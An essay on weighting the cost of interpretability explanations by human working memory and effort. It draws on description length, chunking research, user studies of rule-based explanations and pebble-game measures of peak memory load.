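# Weighting the cost of an explanation by human working memory and mental effort

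## What counting bits measures and what it leaves out

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Nobody writes down the rule a trained network follows, so anyone who wants to know it has to recover it afterwards. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do this using the network's weights and its activations, the intermediate values that arise between input and output. They produce explanations in the form of formulas, diagrams, labelled lists of parts and pseudocode. To judge which explanations are better, they often count bits and prefer the shorter one.

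Bits measure the storage an explanation needs, but not the mental work of following it. Readers differ in knowledge and abilities, and each has to work through the explanation with limited memory and time. An effort measure penalizes an explanation for that work as well as for its length.

There is good reason to think brevity matters in an explanation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that anyone can inspect every weight and operation of a network that plays Go and still be unable to say how it chose one move over another. They argue that compactness has so far been necessary for anything they would call meaningful understanding. Their example is tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games but an unbeatable strategy of three rules. Compactness may not be sufficient, though. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) remark in *A Mathematical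 Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand.

### Faithfulness comes first

Comparing the lengths of rival explanations is of little use unless they match the network equally well. "It computes some mathematical function" is very short, but it is true of every network. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the network, and it has a weaker and a stronger form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful when it produces the same outputs as the network. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the explanation's intermediate values to closely match the network's activations, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs. For example, two programs can sort a list identically by different methods. A description of the first would be behaviourally but not explanatorily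 faithful to the second.

Both kinds are matters of degree, and the right standard depends on the use. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the example of someone who may need a perfect match on a safety-critical range of inputs but can tolerate a loose one elsewhere. Comparisons of length therefore need to hold faithfulness fixed. Otherwise, anyone can shorten an explanation by dropping whatever matters least, which doesn't show that the explanation got better. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) build this requirement into their definition of the problem. The user sets a threshold of faithfulness, and the best explanation is the least complex one that meets it.

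### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

The description length of an explanation is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language. The idea comes from statistics, where the minimum description length principle treats learning as data compression. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates this with a string of 10,000 binary digits that repeats 0001. A one-line program can print this string because it has a regularity, meaning a pattern that allows a shorter description. For a string of coin tosses, the shortest program will almost certainly contain the whole string.

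Most real data are only partly regular, and the two-part code deals with this. To transmit data D, the sender first transmits a hypothesis H and then whatever the receiver still needs to reconstruct D exactly:

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

The first term is the length of the hypothesis in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to correct its errors. If the hypothesis assigns probabilities, the second term is $-\log_2 P(D \mid H)$, so confident mistakes add many bits. A crude hypothesis has a small first term and a large second one, while an over-elaborate hypothesis has the reverse. The best hypothesis under this principle is the one with the smallest total. Gauderis and colleagues apply this to networks, with the explanation as H and the network's behaviour as D. The second term then measures the explanation's unfaithfulness in the same unit as its length.

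The weak point is the first term. As Grünwald warns, the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and quite short in another, which threatens to make the whole procedure arbitrary. Kolmogorov complexity is the classic way out. It is the length of the shortest program that prints the data and then halts, in some general-purpose programming language. In the 1960s Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently proved the invariance theorem, by which the choice of language matters only up to a constant. For any two such languages A and B there is a number c such that, for every D,

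$$|K_A(D) - K_B(D)| \le c$$

Putting an A-interpreter written in B in front of a program in A turns it into a program in B. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on the data, so switching from A to B adds at most a constant to the length of the shortest program. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) extends this guarantee to two-part codes, some of which are universal, meaning that their shortest total length never exceeds that of any other two-part code by more than a constant.

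The theorem is less helpful than it seems for explanations meant for people. An interpreter can run to thousands of bits, while a good explanation of a small network may need only a few hundred, so the constant can be much larger than the length being measured. Grünwald makes the same point about small data sets, where the winning hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax. Also, no program can find the shortest program for arbitrary data, so in practice people use restricted codes that they choose by judgement.

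These definitions do not count time or memory. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (2013) contrasts producing a string from its shortest program, which may take very long, with producing it from a plain "print this" program, which is about as long as the string but takes almost no time. A program's length also gives no usable bound on its running time. According to a result in *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), the longest run among halting programs of up to m bits grows essentially like the largest number that a program of that size can print, which outgrows every computable function. Length does not reflect memory use either, since a program may fill any amount of memory with intermediate results without becoming longer.

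Some versions of description length include a time limit, and some interpretability researchers count computation. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation by how much computing it takes to check the network's behaviour using that explanation, but this measures a computer's time rather than a person's. Gauderis and colleagues, who separate the structural cost of a decomposition from the cost of interpreting its parts, concede that standard complexity assumes unbounded computing capacity and is a poor model of humans.

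### What kind of description should be short?

Some people who build interpretability tools have raised the same doubt. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model, with 67 million parameters, into sums of simple pieces. They trained the pieces so that, on any one input, only a few matter and any combination of the others can be removed without changing the output much. The description they try to keep short consists of the pieces and a list of which ones mattered.

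They then say that the better thing to shorten is probably the description of the forward pass, the whole computation from input to output, including the nonlinear steps where the pieces interact. They call minimising the parameters in use "merely a proxy measure" for this. They have no reason to think their particular penalties are the best ones, and they consider a general measure of computational simplicity an open problem.

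One of their thought experiments shows how a score of this sort can go wrong. Suppose an explanation has one invented piece for every training example, which reproduces the network's output on that example and is inactive on all others. Each input then needs only one piece and the fit to the training data is perfect, but the explanation is a giant lookup table with no bearing on how the network works. Requiring that inactive pieces can be removed in any combination excludes this case, but it is less clear how strict that requirement should be. When the team searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces, the divergence between the original and the altered outputs (zero if they agree) was 0.83 after about 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320. So "equal faithfulness" depends on how thoroughly the tester searches. Bushnaq and colleagues are willing to accept some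 loss of faithfulness, because leaving out barely active circuitry drastically shortens the description and keeps its predictive power in almost all the cases anyone might care about.

Their worry is about the machine's computation, and resolving it would not by itself make an explanation easy for a reader to follow. A forward pass could have a very short description and still take a person all day to follow. A network small enough to count by hand illustrates this.

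### A network that adds modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. This means subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and only much later, rather suddenly, got the rest right, a delay that researchers call grokking.

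For each pair (a, b) the network outputs 113 scores, one for every candidate answer c, and the highest score wins. Nanda and colleagues found that the scores closely follow

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

where the α's are five fitted weights. When c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, every angle is a whole number of turns, and every cosine equals 1. Take 100 + 50, where the right answer is 37, and set all the weights to 1 for simplicity. Candidate 37 scores 5. Candidate 45 shows why one frequency would not be enough. With k = 14 alone it scores 0.998, almost a tie, because eight steps of 14 come to 112, one short of a full circle. Frequencies 41 and 42 favour 45 as well, at 0.82 and 0.99, but 35 and 52 count against it, at −0.99 and −0.42, and its total is only about 1.4.

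The evidence for the formula is strong by the standards of the field. It accounts for 95% of the variance in the scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores significantly raises the network's loss (its average error on the task), while removing everything else lowers it by 70%. That improvement counts a little against the formula's faithfulness, because a formula that does the task better than the network leaves out something the network does.

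Later work has left the score formula standing and unsettled the route to it. Nanda and colleagues held that the network places each number on a circle and then adds angles, using the identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

and its counterpart for the sine. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this the Clock algorithm and reported that networks with a simpler attention mechanism use another, the Pizza. It averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, and the scores then weaken for pairs that lie nearly opposite each other. Yip and colleagues objected that both teams had treated one layer as a black box. In Pizza networks they interpret that layer as doing numerical integration, with each unit supplying one rectangle under a curve.

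Then Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had published and found nearly the same structure in both, a flat disc with more than 99% of the variance in two dimensions. They conclude that the Clock representation is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. Their networks added modulo 59, so applying the result to the 113 network is an extrapolation, though they studied the same type of attention. The sum of cosines is not in dispute. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) still treats it as the established account of how such networks score their candidates. So the formula describes the scores well, but the intermediate steps that Nanda's team proposed are doubtful.

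### Three accounts of the same network

The crudest explanation is a table of the network's answer for every pair. It has 12,769 entries, each worth log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, or about 87,000 bits in all. (Since a + b = b + a, storing each unordered pair once could nearly halve that.) To predict the network's answer, the reader finds a row and a column and reads one entry. The table is never wrong, so the two-part code adds no bits for corrections. But it also conveys no understanding, and Yip and colleagues call this kind of exhaustive listing a "null interpretation" when someone offers it as an account of a layer. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't reflect the table's length. A one-line program can print the table, so its complexity is tiny, but a person reading the printout still has 12,769 entries to deal with and no rule that summarizes them.

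The trigonometric account is far shorter. Picking five frequencies out of the 56 distinct ones takes about 22 bits, five weights at 16 bits each take 80, and the formula fits on one line. A few hundred bits should be enough, provided the language already contains the cosine. But a reader who applies the formula as written has to evaluate five cosines for each of 113 candidates, 565 in all, then add the five terms for each candidate and find the largest total. Doing this by hand takes hours for a single answer. A reader who notices that the cosines all reach 1 only at the right answer can skip the calculation, but is then using a different explanation to predict.

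That third explanation, "add and wrap round", is to add a and b and subtract 113 if the total is above 112. It takes a few dozen characters and a few seconds, and it is right for every pair. The network's loss on the pairs it never trained on is so low that one wrong answer would have raised it more than a hundredfold. None of the rule is redundant. Without the wrapping, it fails on 6,328 pairs, and correcting those takes about 43,000 bits. But the rule doesn't describe the network's mechanism at all, and it is equally true of a pocket calculator, the table, and any other network that has learned the task.

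Which account is shortest depends on what it has to reproduce. If the data are the 12,769 answers, "add and wrap round" is shortest. If they are the network's scores, there are 113³ (about 1.4 million) numbers to reproduce, and the short rule is nearly useless. The formula explains 95% of the variance in the scores, which saves roughly two bits per score on a standard Gaussian approximation, or about three million bits in total. The comparison also depends on the modulus n. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) shows that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of n, so the work of applying the formula grows as n log n terms. The table grows as n² entries, while the short rule hardly changes.

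None of these bit counts tracks what the accounts demand of a person. The table is the longest of the three but nearly the easiest to use, while the formula is short but exhausting. At least four different demands are involved. The first is the number of items to grasp, where an item is a chunk, a group of elements that the reader stores and recalls as one. The second is peak load, the largest number of items the reader must hold at once in working memory, the small store that keeps information available during use. The third is the step count, the number of elementary operations between an input and the predicted output, which includes the 565 cosines. The fourth depends on the reader's library, the set of concepts the reader can use by name without an explanation. For someone who has never met a cosine, the one-line formula becomes longer because it must also explain what a cosine is.

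## Chunks, or what a reader treats as one item

Where one item in an explanation ends and the next begins depends on the reader. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) defines a chunk as a collection of concepts with strong associations to one another and much weaker ones to other chunks currently in use. These associations are in the reader's long-term memory, so the number of chunks in a text can differ between readers.

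The letters FBI are three symbols. If all 26 letters are equally likely, they carry about 14 bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. For most Americans they are one chunk, and for someone who has never heard of the bureau they are probably three. A named concept is also different from a chunk. An author can create one in half a line ("call these forty neurons G7"), but the name doesn't help readers' memory until they have learned what it stands for. People can also form chunks without names, as when they learn that two colours go together but have no word for the pair.

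### Seven, then four

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, started from the idea that bits limit immediate memory, as they seem to limit the ability to identify a stimulus. When listeners hear one tone and have to say which of several it was, they begin to confuse the tones once there are more than about six, or roughly 2.5 bits. The limits for judging loudness, saltiness and the length of a line are similar. People can recall about seven decimal digits, which at 3.3 bits each is 23 bits in all. If bits limited memory, they should therefore recall only two or three words drawn at random from a list of 1,000, since each word carries about 10 bits.

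Miller reports an experiment by Hayes in which people could repeat about nine binary digits or five one-syllable words. Nine binary digits carry nine bits and five words carry about fifty, so people recalled more than five times as much information with the words, but only slightly more than half as many items. Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a limited number of chunks, almost regardless of how many bits each one contains. He also admitted that nobody was very definite about what a chunk is. The five words could also be counted as about fifteen phonemes (speech sounds), and he relied only on intuition in treating the words as the items people recalled.

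If memory is limited by the number of chunks, people can hold more by packing more into each one. Sidney Smith tried this on 20 people, who could repeat 9 binary digits or 7 octal digits (0 to 7). He taught them to rename groups of binary digits, for example 101 as 5. With groups of three, people who can hold 7 octal digits should be able to hold 21 binary digits. After five or ten minutes of study, people said they understood the scheme. Their spans increased, but by less than this reasoning predicts, and the shortfall grew with the size of the groups. Miller argued that the translation has to be almost automatic, because otherwise people lose part of the next group while still working out the last one. Smith then drilled himself for much longer and reached about 40 binary digits.

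Cowan thinks that Miller meant the number seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. In ordinary span tests, people silently rehearse and group the digits as they hear them, so their scores don't show how many separate chunks they hold. Cowan therefore looked at experiments that make rehearsal and grouping difficult, for example by showing too many items at once or by having people repeat a single word aloud. People in these experiments held about four chunks on average, with a range of three to five. He leaves out tasks in which people must store and process at the same time, such as comparing each new item with the one three places back. Following an explanation and tracing a program by hand are both tasks of this kind, so four is probably somewhat high for a reader who is also calculating.

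Estimates of memory span vary with the material and the test. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* lists spans of around eight for digits, close to six for concrete words, four to five for colours and only one to two for drawings of shaded cubes. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and Cowan in which even the unit of capacity changed with the test. When people had to recall words in strict order, they did about equally well with eight single words and with four well-learned pairs, which looks like a limit on words. With more lenient scoring, they did equally well with six single words and six pairs, which looks like a limit on chunks. When the experimenters blocked silent rehearsal, people recalled about three chunks, whatever the chunks' size. On this evidence, a hard cutoff at four or seven items in an effort measure would be difficult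 to defend, and a measure that rises with the number of chunks is much safer.

### The circularity

The four-chunk limit can be made to fit almost any result if the size of the chunks is inferred from how much a person recalls. For example, if someone repeats a string of twelve letters without a mistake, a supporter of the limit will say that the letters must have formed groups of about three, but may have no evidence for the groups except that the person recalled twelve letters.

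Cowan acknowledges that for most of the studies in his review, there was no direct evidence of whether people formed chunks, so he infers it from the demands of each task. His defence is that the resulting estimates agree closely across very different experiments. This agreement is some evidence for his approach, though the rules used to select the experiments could also have helped to produce it.

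Chunks are hard to measure directly. Gilchrist (2015), in *How should we measure chunks?*, points out that the usual methods identify them from a person's recall, by looking for long pauses or for places where errors become more likely. These methods can disagree. In her example, a participant hears "The man ordered a scone and waited for his coffee" and recalls "The man ordered a scone waited coffee". One method counts one chunk because the participant recalled at least one word from the sentence, while another counts three because it treats each gap in the word-for-word recall as a boundary.

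A better approach is to establish what the chunks are before the test. *Constant Capacity in an Immediate Serial-Recall Task* (2004) reports an experiment in which people were trained on word pairs to different degrees and then recalled lists. People recalled more words after more training, but the number of chunks they recalled, counting a learned pair as one, stayed roughly constant. Simon's *How Big Is a Chunk?* (1974) had proposed determining chunk size by combining data from several experiments, which also avoids inferring the size from the same recall score it is meant to explain.

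Anyone scoring explanations has the same problem. If the scorer infers that a diagram contained few chunks because readers found it easy, the chunk count predicts nothing. The scorer has to get the count from another source, such as a record of what the readers have studied or a separate test of what they know. Calculating it from the explanation would be even more convenient.

### Is chunking a kind of compression?

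Mathy and Feldman (2012), in *What's magic about magic numbers?*, define a chunk as a unit in a maximally compressed code, an idea they take from Kolmogorov complexity. They gave people sequences containing patterns of varying length and found that memory span consistently depended on the sequence's compressed length. If this is right, one can calculate the number of chunks from the material in advance.

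The number of chunks in a string depends on the code the reader has for it. *Compression in Visual Working Memory* (Brady, Konkle and Alvarez, 2009) illustrates chunking with the strings FBICIA and HSGABJ. Each has six letters, or about 28 bits if all letters are equally likely. A reader who knows the American agencies can store FBICIA as two chunks, which leaves room for two more under a limit of four. HSGABJ contains no familiar groups, so it needs six places and doesn't fit. For a reader who doesn't know the agencies, the two strings are about equally hard. A general-purpose programming language doesn't give FBICIA a shorter description either, since it has no short command for "FBI". By contrast, anyone who knows the letters can shorten ABCABC to "ABC twice".

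Readers can save space by using patterns in the material or what they have already stored in memory. *Organization in Working Memory is Driven by the Compressibility of Information* reports that response times and errors depend on compressibility even when people have to discover the patterns on the spot. When readers use what they have stored, the relevant code is their own memory. The choice of code matters here because the invariance theorem only limits the difference between codes to a constant, and for a six-letter string that constant determines the result. This also explains how compression can matter even though Miller found that the number of bits doesn't. He calculated bits from the number of words on the experimenter's list, but people already have each of those words stored as a unit.

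Brady and colleagues tested the idea with material that nobody had learned beforehand. Twenty people saw four objects for one second, each a coloured circle inside another. After another second they had to name the colour at one of the eight positions. The colours were paired at random for half of the people, while for the rest about 80% of the objects came from four favoured pairs, such as red inside blue. The random group remembered 2.7 colours on average, after a correction for guessing. The patterned group remembered 5.4 by the ninth block of 60 trials, but this fell to 3.0 when the experimenters removed the pattern in the tenth block.

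The arithmetic fits this well. There are 56 ways to put one of eight colours inside a different one, so a random object carries log₂ 56 ≈ 5.8 bits. In the patterned condition, each of the four favoured pairs had a probability of 0.2151 and each of the other 52 had 0.0027, for an average of about 3.1 bits per object, ignoring the rule that every colour appears once per display. The information per object fell by nearly half while the number of colours remembered doubled.

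A rival explanation of such gains is that people store every item in full and use long-term memory to repair a faded trace afterwards, much as a reader can fill in a smudged letter in a familiar word. Norris, Kalm and Hall (2019) contrast this process, which psychologists call redintegration, with compression in *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory*. Only compression would free space for other items. If a reader compresses the string FBICIAXQ, the two agencies and the letters X and Q take one place each, so the familiar letters make room for the unfamiliar ones. If the reader only repairs the string, all eight letters take up space from the start, and knowing about the FBI doesn't help with X and Q.

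The colour experiment favours compression on this point. People in the patterned group also remembered the rare pairs better when these shared a display with favoured ones. When they got a rare pair wrong, they named the usual partner only 9% of the time, less than the 14% expected by chance, so they weren't simply guessing that partner. However, the group had only ten people, and colours are very different from sentences or diagrams.

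Norris and colleagues describe later work by Cowan's team in which recall of words did not depend simply on the number of chunks. With the number of chunks held constant, people did worse when the lists contained more words. When the experimenters lengthened the lists with single words, people did better than a fixed limit on chunks would allow. The best-fitting model had to assume that a chunk can break into its components and that some chunks may stay in long-term memory, where they don't count against the limit. An effort measure that counts every chunk as one unit, whatever its size, will therefore underestimate the effort that large chunks take.

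### What readers do with a new definition

The most direct evidence about explanations comes from two sets of experiments by an overlapping team at Harvard and Google. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people online for *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, and Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 for *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They used tests to screen out people who were rushing through for the money, which left 452 and 367 participants, respectively.

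Participants read that a machine learning system had studied some aliens and was recommending food for them or, in a parallel "clinical" version, medicine. The researchers used aliens so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. The explanation was a decision set, a list of rules with conditions on the left and recommendations on the right. A typical rule pairs the condition "calm or nodding and sunny" with the recommendation "spices or vegetables and grains". The researchers wrote these rules by hand to resemble a learning system's output.

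Lage and colleagues used three tasks. In simulation, people saw the observations and the rules and chose a recommendation. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules. In the counterfactual task, one observation changed and they said whether the recommendation's correctness also changed. Narayanan and colleagues used only verification.

Both teams varied the explanations in the same three ways, each in a separate experiment. They changed the size, from 2 to 10 lines and from 2 to 5 terms in each output, how often the input conditions recurred, and the number of new concepts, from one to five. A concept was a combination of conditions that came up repeatedly. They either gave the concept a name and its own line, which they call explicit, or wrote out its conditions in full wherever they were needed, which they call implicit.

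The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for people who answered correctly.

| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues, recipes | Narayanan and colleagues, clinical | Lage and colleagues, recipes | Lage and colleagues, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more output term | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
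| Concepts implicit, not explicit | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

A new concept had between about two and a half and six times the effect of an extra output term. Adding concepts and making them explicit both had statistically significant effects in all four columns after correction for the number of tests. Repetition was significant after this correction only in the first column. Extra lines had a clear effect in 2018, but in 2019 lines and output terms were significant in only one of the two versions. Going by the printed p-values, this was the clinical version, although the paper's text gives it as the recipe version.

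Simulation was the quickest task in every experiment. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer on counterfactual questions and made more errors, perhaps because they first had to work out the original answer.

Changing the explanation had little effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect, while Narayanan and colleagues found that people made slightly more mistakes with longer explanations and, oddly, slightly fewer when explanations contained more concepts. Both teams told people to put accuracy before speed and removed those who failed the practice questions, so it makes sense that harder explanations mainly slowed people down.

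Satisfaction ratings mostly followed response speed. On the 2019 scale, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard), an extra concept added 0.18 to 0.25 points, an extra output term 0.12 and an extra line 0.05. People tended to prefer implicit concepts, though this was significant in only one of the four cases. Lage and colleagues note that the participants were paid online workers, who earned more per hour by answering faster, so the ratings may not be evidence independent of speed.

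Some of the five or six seconds per concept should probably be attributed to the number of inference steps rather than the number of chunks. The researchers made every concept necessary to the answer so that nobody could skip to the relevant one. Each extra concept therefore required another inference, whereas a reader could glance past an extra line that didn't apply.

More surprisingly, people were slower when a concept had a name. Both teams had predicted the opposite, which would follow if naming a group of conditions turned it into one item. But the teams use "cognitive chunk" for any recurring combination of conditions, whether or not the reader has learned it. By Cowan's definition, a chunk needs strong associations in long-term memory, so a new definition is not yet a chunk. These readers saw each explanation for only one question before moving on to a different alien with different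 rules. In one example, "windy" meant that the alien was checking the news or coughing, so any associations readers already had with the word were wrong.

Smith's subjects had five or ten minutes with one recoding scheme and still couldn't translate fast enough to get the full benefit. Readers in the alien study had far less practice. Their explanation also stayed on the screen, so they never had to remember it and had little to gain from a shorter form in memory. The name made them look in two places, first at the line that used it and then at the line that defined it. Lage and colleagues also suggest this, and ask whether familiarity with the concept would change the result.

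So the experiments measure how much effort a definition takes on first reading, which is useful because many explanations are read only once. They can't show how much effort it takes once a reader has learned it. Testing that would require training some readers on the concepts until they no longer looked them up, then comparing their times with those of untrained readers. A definition that comes up often enough might then be worth the effort of learning.

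### Counting chunks in a chart

*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) builds a chunk count into the procedure that produces the explanation. It works with generalized additive models, which predict an outcome (here mostly house prices) by adding up one curve for each input. Each curve gets its own graph, and a dozen wiggly graphs are hard to take in. The usual simple alternative is a sparse linear model, which keeps a few inputs and gives each a single weight. COGAM combines the two by graphing the inputs that need curves, reducing others to a single "lollipop" bar each and dropping the rest.

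To score a chart, the team counts visual chunks. Research on how people read graphs suggests that they split a line wherever it changes direction, so a curve with three turning points has four chunks. The total load is then

$$\text{load} \propto V + \alpha L + \beta B$$

where V is the number of chunks in all the curves, L is the number of straight-line graphs and B is the number of lollipops. The constants α and β say how a straight line and a lollipop compare with one chunk of a curve.

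Abdul and colleagues estimated these constants from reading time. They showed each of 305 people one of 27 charts and asked them to study it for a memory test. A regression on the logarithm of reading time, with age and recall accuracy as controls, explained 34% of the variance, which is respectable for data of this kind but leaves most of the differences between readers unexplained.

The regression results raise two problems for the formula. Once the regression included the number of curved graphs, the coefficient for the number of chunks within them was negative (−0.073, against +0.385 for each graph), so more turning points went with slightly less reading time. Because the two counts rose nearly together across the charts, the team merged them into one positive coefficient of 0.039 and suggested that people process several chunks of a curve in batches. Another possible explanation is that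 people treat the whole curve as one chunk. The published β of 0.686 is also doubtful. Dividing the lollipop coefficient (0.048) by the coefficient for curves gives about 1.2, while dividing it by the coefficient for straight lines gives a figure close to 0.686. A lollipop is quicker to read than a straight-line graph either way, but it is quicker than a piece of a curve only if the published β is right.

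The idea of trading load against accuracy had better support. Across four datasets the program produced many charts between the two extremes, and on two of the datasets some were as accurate as the full set of curves with a load as low as the sparse model's. Accuracy here means how well a chart predicts the actual outcome, such as the price of a house, not how closely it matches another model. In a final study with 398 people, readers took about as long to read the COGAM chart as the sparse one. They were slower with the full set of curves and recalled it less well. But the full curves were best when people could look at the chart while working out how the price would change if one input did. COGAM came second and the sparse model last. The right number of chunks therefore depends on what the reader has to do.

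These readers were also not typical, since nearly four in five of the 1,858 people who attempted the final study failed a test of reading charts. Those who failed presumably did not treat a line on a graph as one chunk.

### Chunks in a network

None of these experiments used an explanation of a neural network's internals. Narayanan and colleagues say in a footnote that introducing a concept is like naming a node in a complex model such as a neural network. Interpretability researchers often label circuits, which are sets of parts that together do a recognisable job, and learned features, which are patterns in the activations that seem to stand for something. These experiments did not test whether a reader treats each such label as one chunk.

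The evidence so far doesn't support that. Forty neurons may be tightly connected and always active together, but this is an association in the network, and a chunk requires one in the reader's memory. The cosine formula for the network that adds modulo 113 has five terms regardless of who reads it, but a reader fluent in trigonometry sees one shape, a wave that peaks at the right answer, repeated at five frequencies, while a reader who isn't sees a row of symbols.

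The memory experiments suggest some tests for circuits. If readers have learned a label as a chunk, they should be able to use it without going back to the definition. When they redraw the circuit from memory, they should draw the label's parts together and pause between groups. Remembering the label instead of its parts should also leave more room in memory for other things, as the favoured colour pairs did. Researchers could train readers on a set of labels and run these checks before counting anything, which would keep the count independent of the readers' later performance.

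Labels need particular care when they seem familiar to readers. If someone calls a feature "legal language", the reader already has a chunk for that, and it takes almost no effort to hold in memory. But the feature may respond to only some legal texts and to many numbered lists as well. As with "windy", the reader will then predict from the ordinary meaning of the words and get some inputs wrong. Counting chunks or timing the reader would not catch this, but a simulation task would if it included inputs that fit the label but don't activate the feature, or the reverse.

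## How much a reader must hold in mind at once

Once we know what counts as one item for a given reader, we can count peak load, the most items the reader has to hold in mind at any one moment. Peak load need not rise with length or the number of steps. Someone adding up fifty prices on a receipt does 49 additions but only ever needs to hold the running total and the next price. Someone who hears a nine-digit number and has to say it backwards has a much shorter task, but must hold all nine digits before starting.

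### The width of a proof

Hanna (2014), in *The Width of a Proof*, discusses a measure proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Mathematicians praise proofs as elegant or transparent without being able to say exactly what they mean, and Gowers hoped to find something more precise by asking why some proofs are easier to remember than others. He tentatively defined a proof's width as the number of steps, or "step-generating thoughts", that a person has to hold in mind at once. He took the term from theoretical computer science, where it refers to the storage an algorithm needs. Length is the number of lines of argument, so a long proof can have a small width.

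Mental arithmetic gives a simple example. The usual way to multiply 47 by 52 is to work out 47 × 2 = 94, remember the 94 while working out 47 × 50 = 2,350, and then add the two. Gowers's alternative is to notice that 47 × 53 = (50 − 3)(50 + 3) = 2,500 − 9, and then subtract 47. This leaves only one running total to keep in mind, which goes from 2,500 to 2,491 to 2,444.

Proofs can work the same way. One proof that √2 is irrational starts from the assumption that √2 = p/q in lowest terms and uses the identity √2 = (2 − √2)/(√2 − 1). Putting p/q for √2 on the right gives (2q − p)/(p − q), a fraction with a smaller numerator and denominator, which contradicts the assumption that p/q was in lowest terms. Anyone who remembers that odd-looking identity can work out the rest.

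Gowers defines width as the most a reader must hold in mind at once, but Hanna also describes it as the total number of distinct ideas needed to complete the proof. These can differ a lot. A proof that checks ten unrelated cases may need ten ideas, but the reader can forget each case after finishing it. The load on working memory depends on the peak, though the total matters more to someone who wants to remember the proof next week.

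Two of Hanna's objections apply to any count of this sort. The first is that digits, rules and concepts each count as one item, although keeping the difference of two squares in mind may well take more capacity than keeping a few digits. She suggests giving them different weights. The second is that the count ignores how long each item has to stay in memory. Gowers concedes that width is hard to discuss precisely as a psychological concept, though it is easier to be precise about a computation.

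### The pebble game

Computer scientists have studied the same quantity since the 1970s, using a one-player game. Sethi introduced it to study how much memory a simple program needs, according to *Introduction to data movement and pebble-game models* (Marchal, 2020). The board is a graph of the computation, in which each node is a value and arrows run from the inputs of a step to its result. A pebble on a node means that its value is in memory. The player may put a pebble on one of the program's inputs or remove any pebble at any time, but may put one on a result only while all the values that feed directly into it have pebbles. The score is the largest number of pebbles on the board at once. The lowest score that any way of playing can achieve is what *New Wine into Old Wineskins* (Nordström, 2015) calls the pebbling price of the graph.

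A pebble represents an item the reader holds in mind, and removing the pebble represents forgetting the item. Suppose an explanation adds eight numbers, a to h, by adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, then adding the two results. Eight of its fifteen lines give the numbers, and each of the other seven adds two values. The table shows two orders for these lines and how many values the reader holds just after each line, before forgetting those no longer needed.

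| Line | Branch by branch | Held | Level by level | Held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 | a | 1 |
| 2 | b | 2 | b | 2 |
| 3 | a + b | 3 | c | 3 |
| 4 | c | 2 | d | 4 |
| 5 | d | 3 | e | 5 |
| 6 | c + d | 4 | f | 6 |
| 7 | left half | 3 | g | 7 |
| 8 | e | 2 | h | 8 |
| 9 | f | 3 | a + b | 9 |
| 10 | e + f | 4 | c + d | 8 |
| 11 | g | 3 | e + f | 7 |
| 12 | h | 4 | g + h | 6 |
| 13 | g + h | 5 | left half | 5 |
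| 14 | right half | 4 | right half | 4 |
| 15 | total | 3 | total | 3 |

The text and the additions are the same in both columns, but the peak is five in one and nine in the other. The order of presentation is therefore part of the cost, and counting bits misses it. (Nine assumes that the reader takes in all eight inputs first. Fetching each pair only when it is needed brings the level-by-level peak down to six.)

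Every order requires the reader to hold at least five items at once. Marchal proves this by considering the moment when the reader takes in the last input, say h. The reader must already hold everything else in some form, and the most compact form is three items: g, e + f and the left half. With h that makes four, and g + h is the fifth. The gap between the two orders grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, the peak is 12 items branch by branch and 1,025 level by level.

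These numbers depend slightly on whether a result may replace one of its own inputs. Van Emde Boas and van Leeuwen show in *Move Rules and Trade-Offs in the Pebble Game* that allowing this lowers the minimum by exactly one. The differences between orders are therefore more meaningful than the absolute counts.

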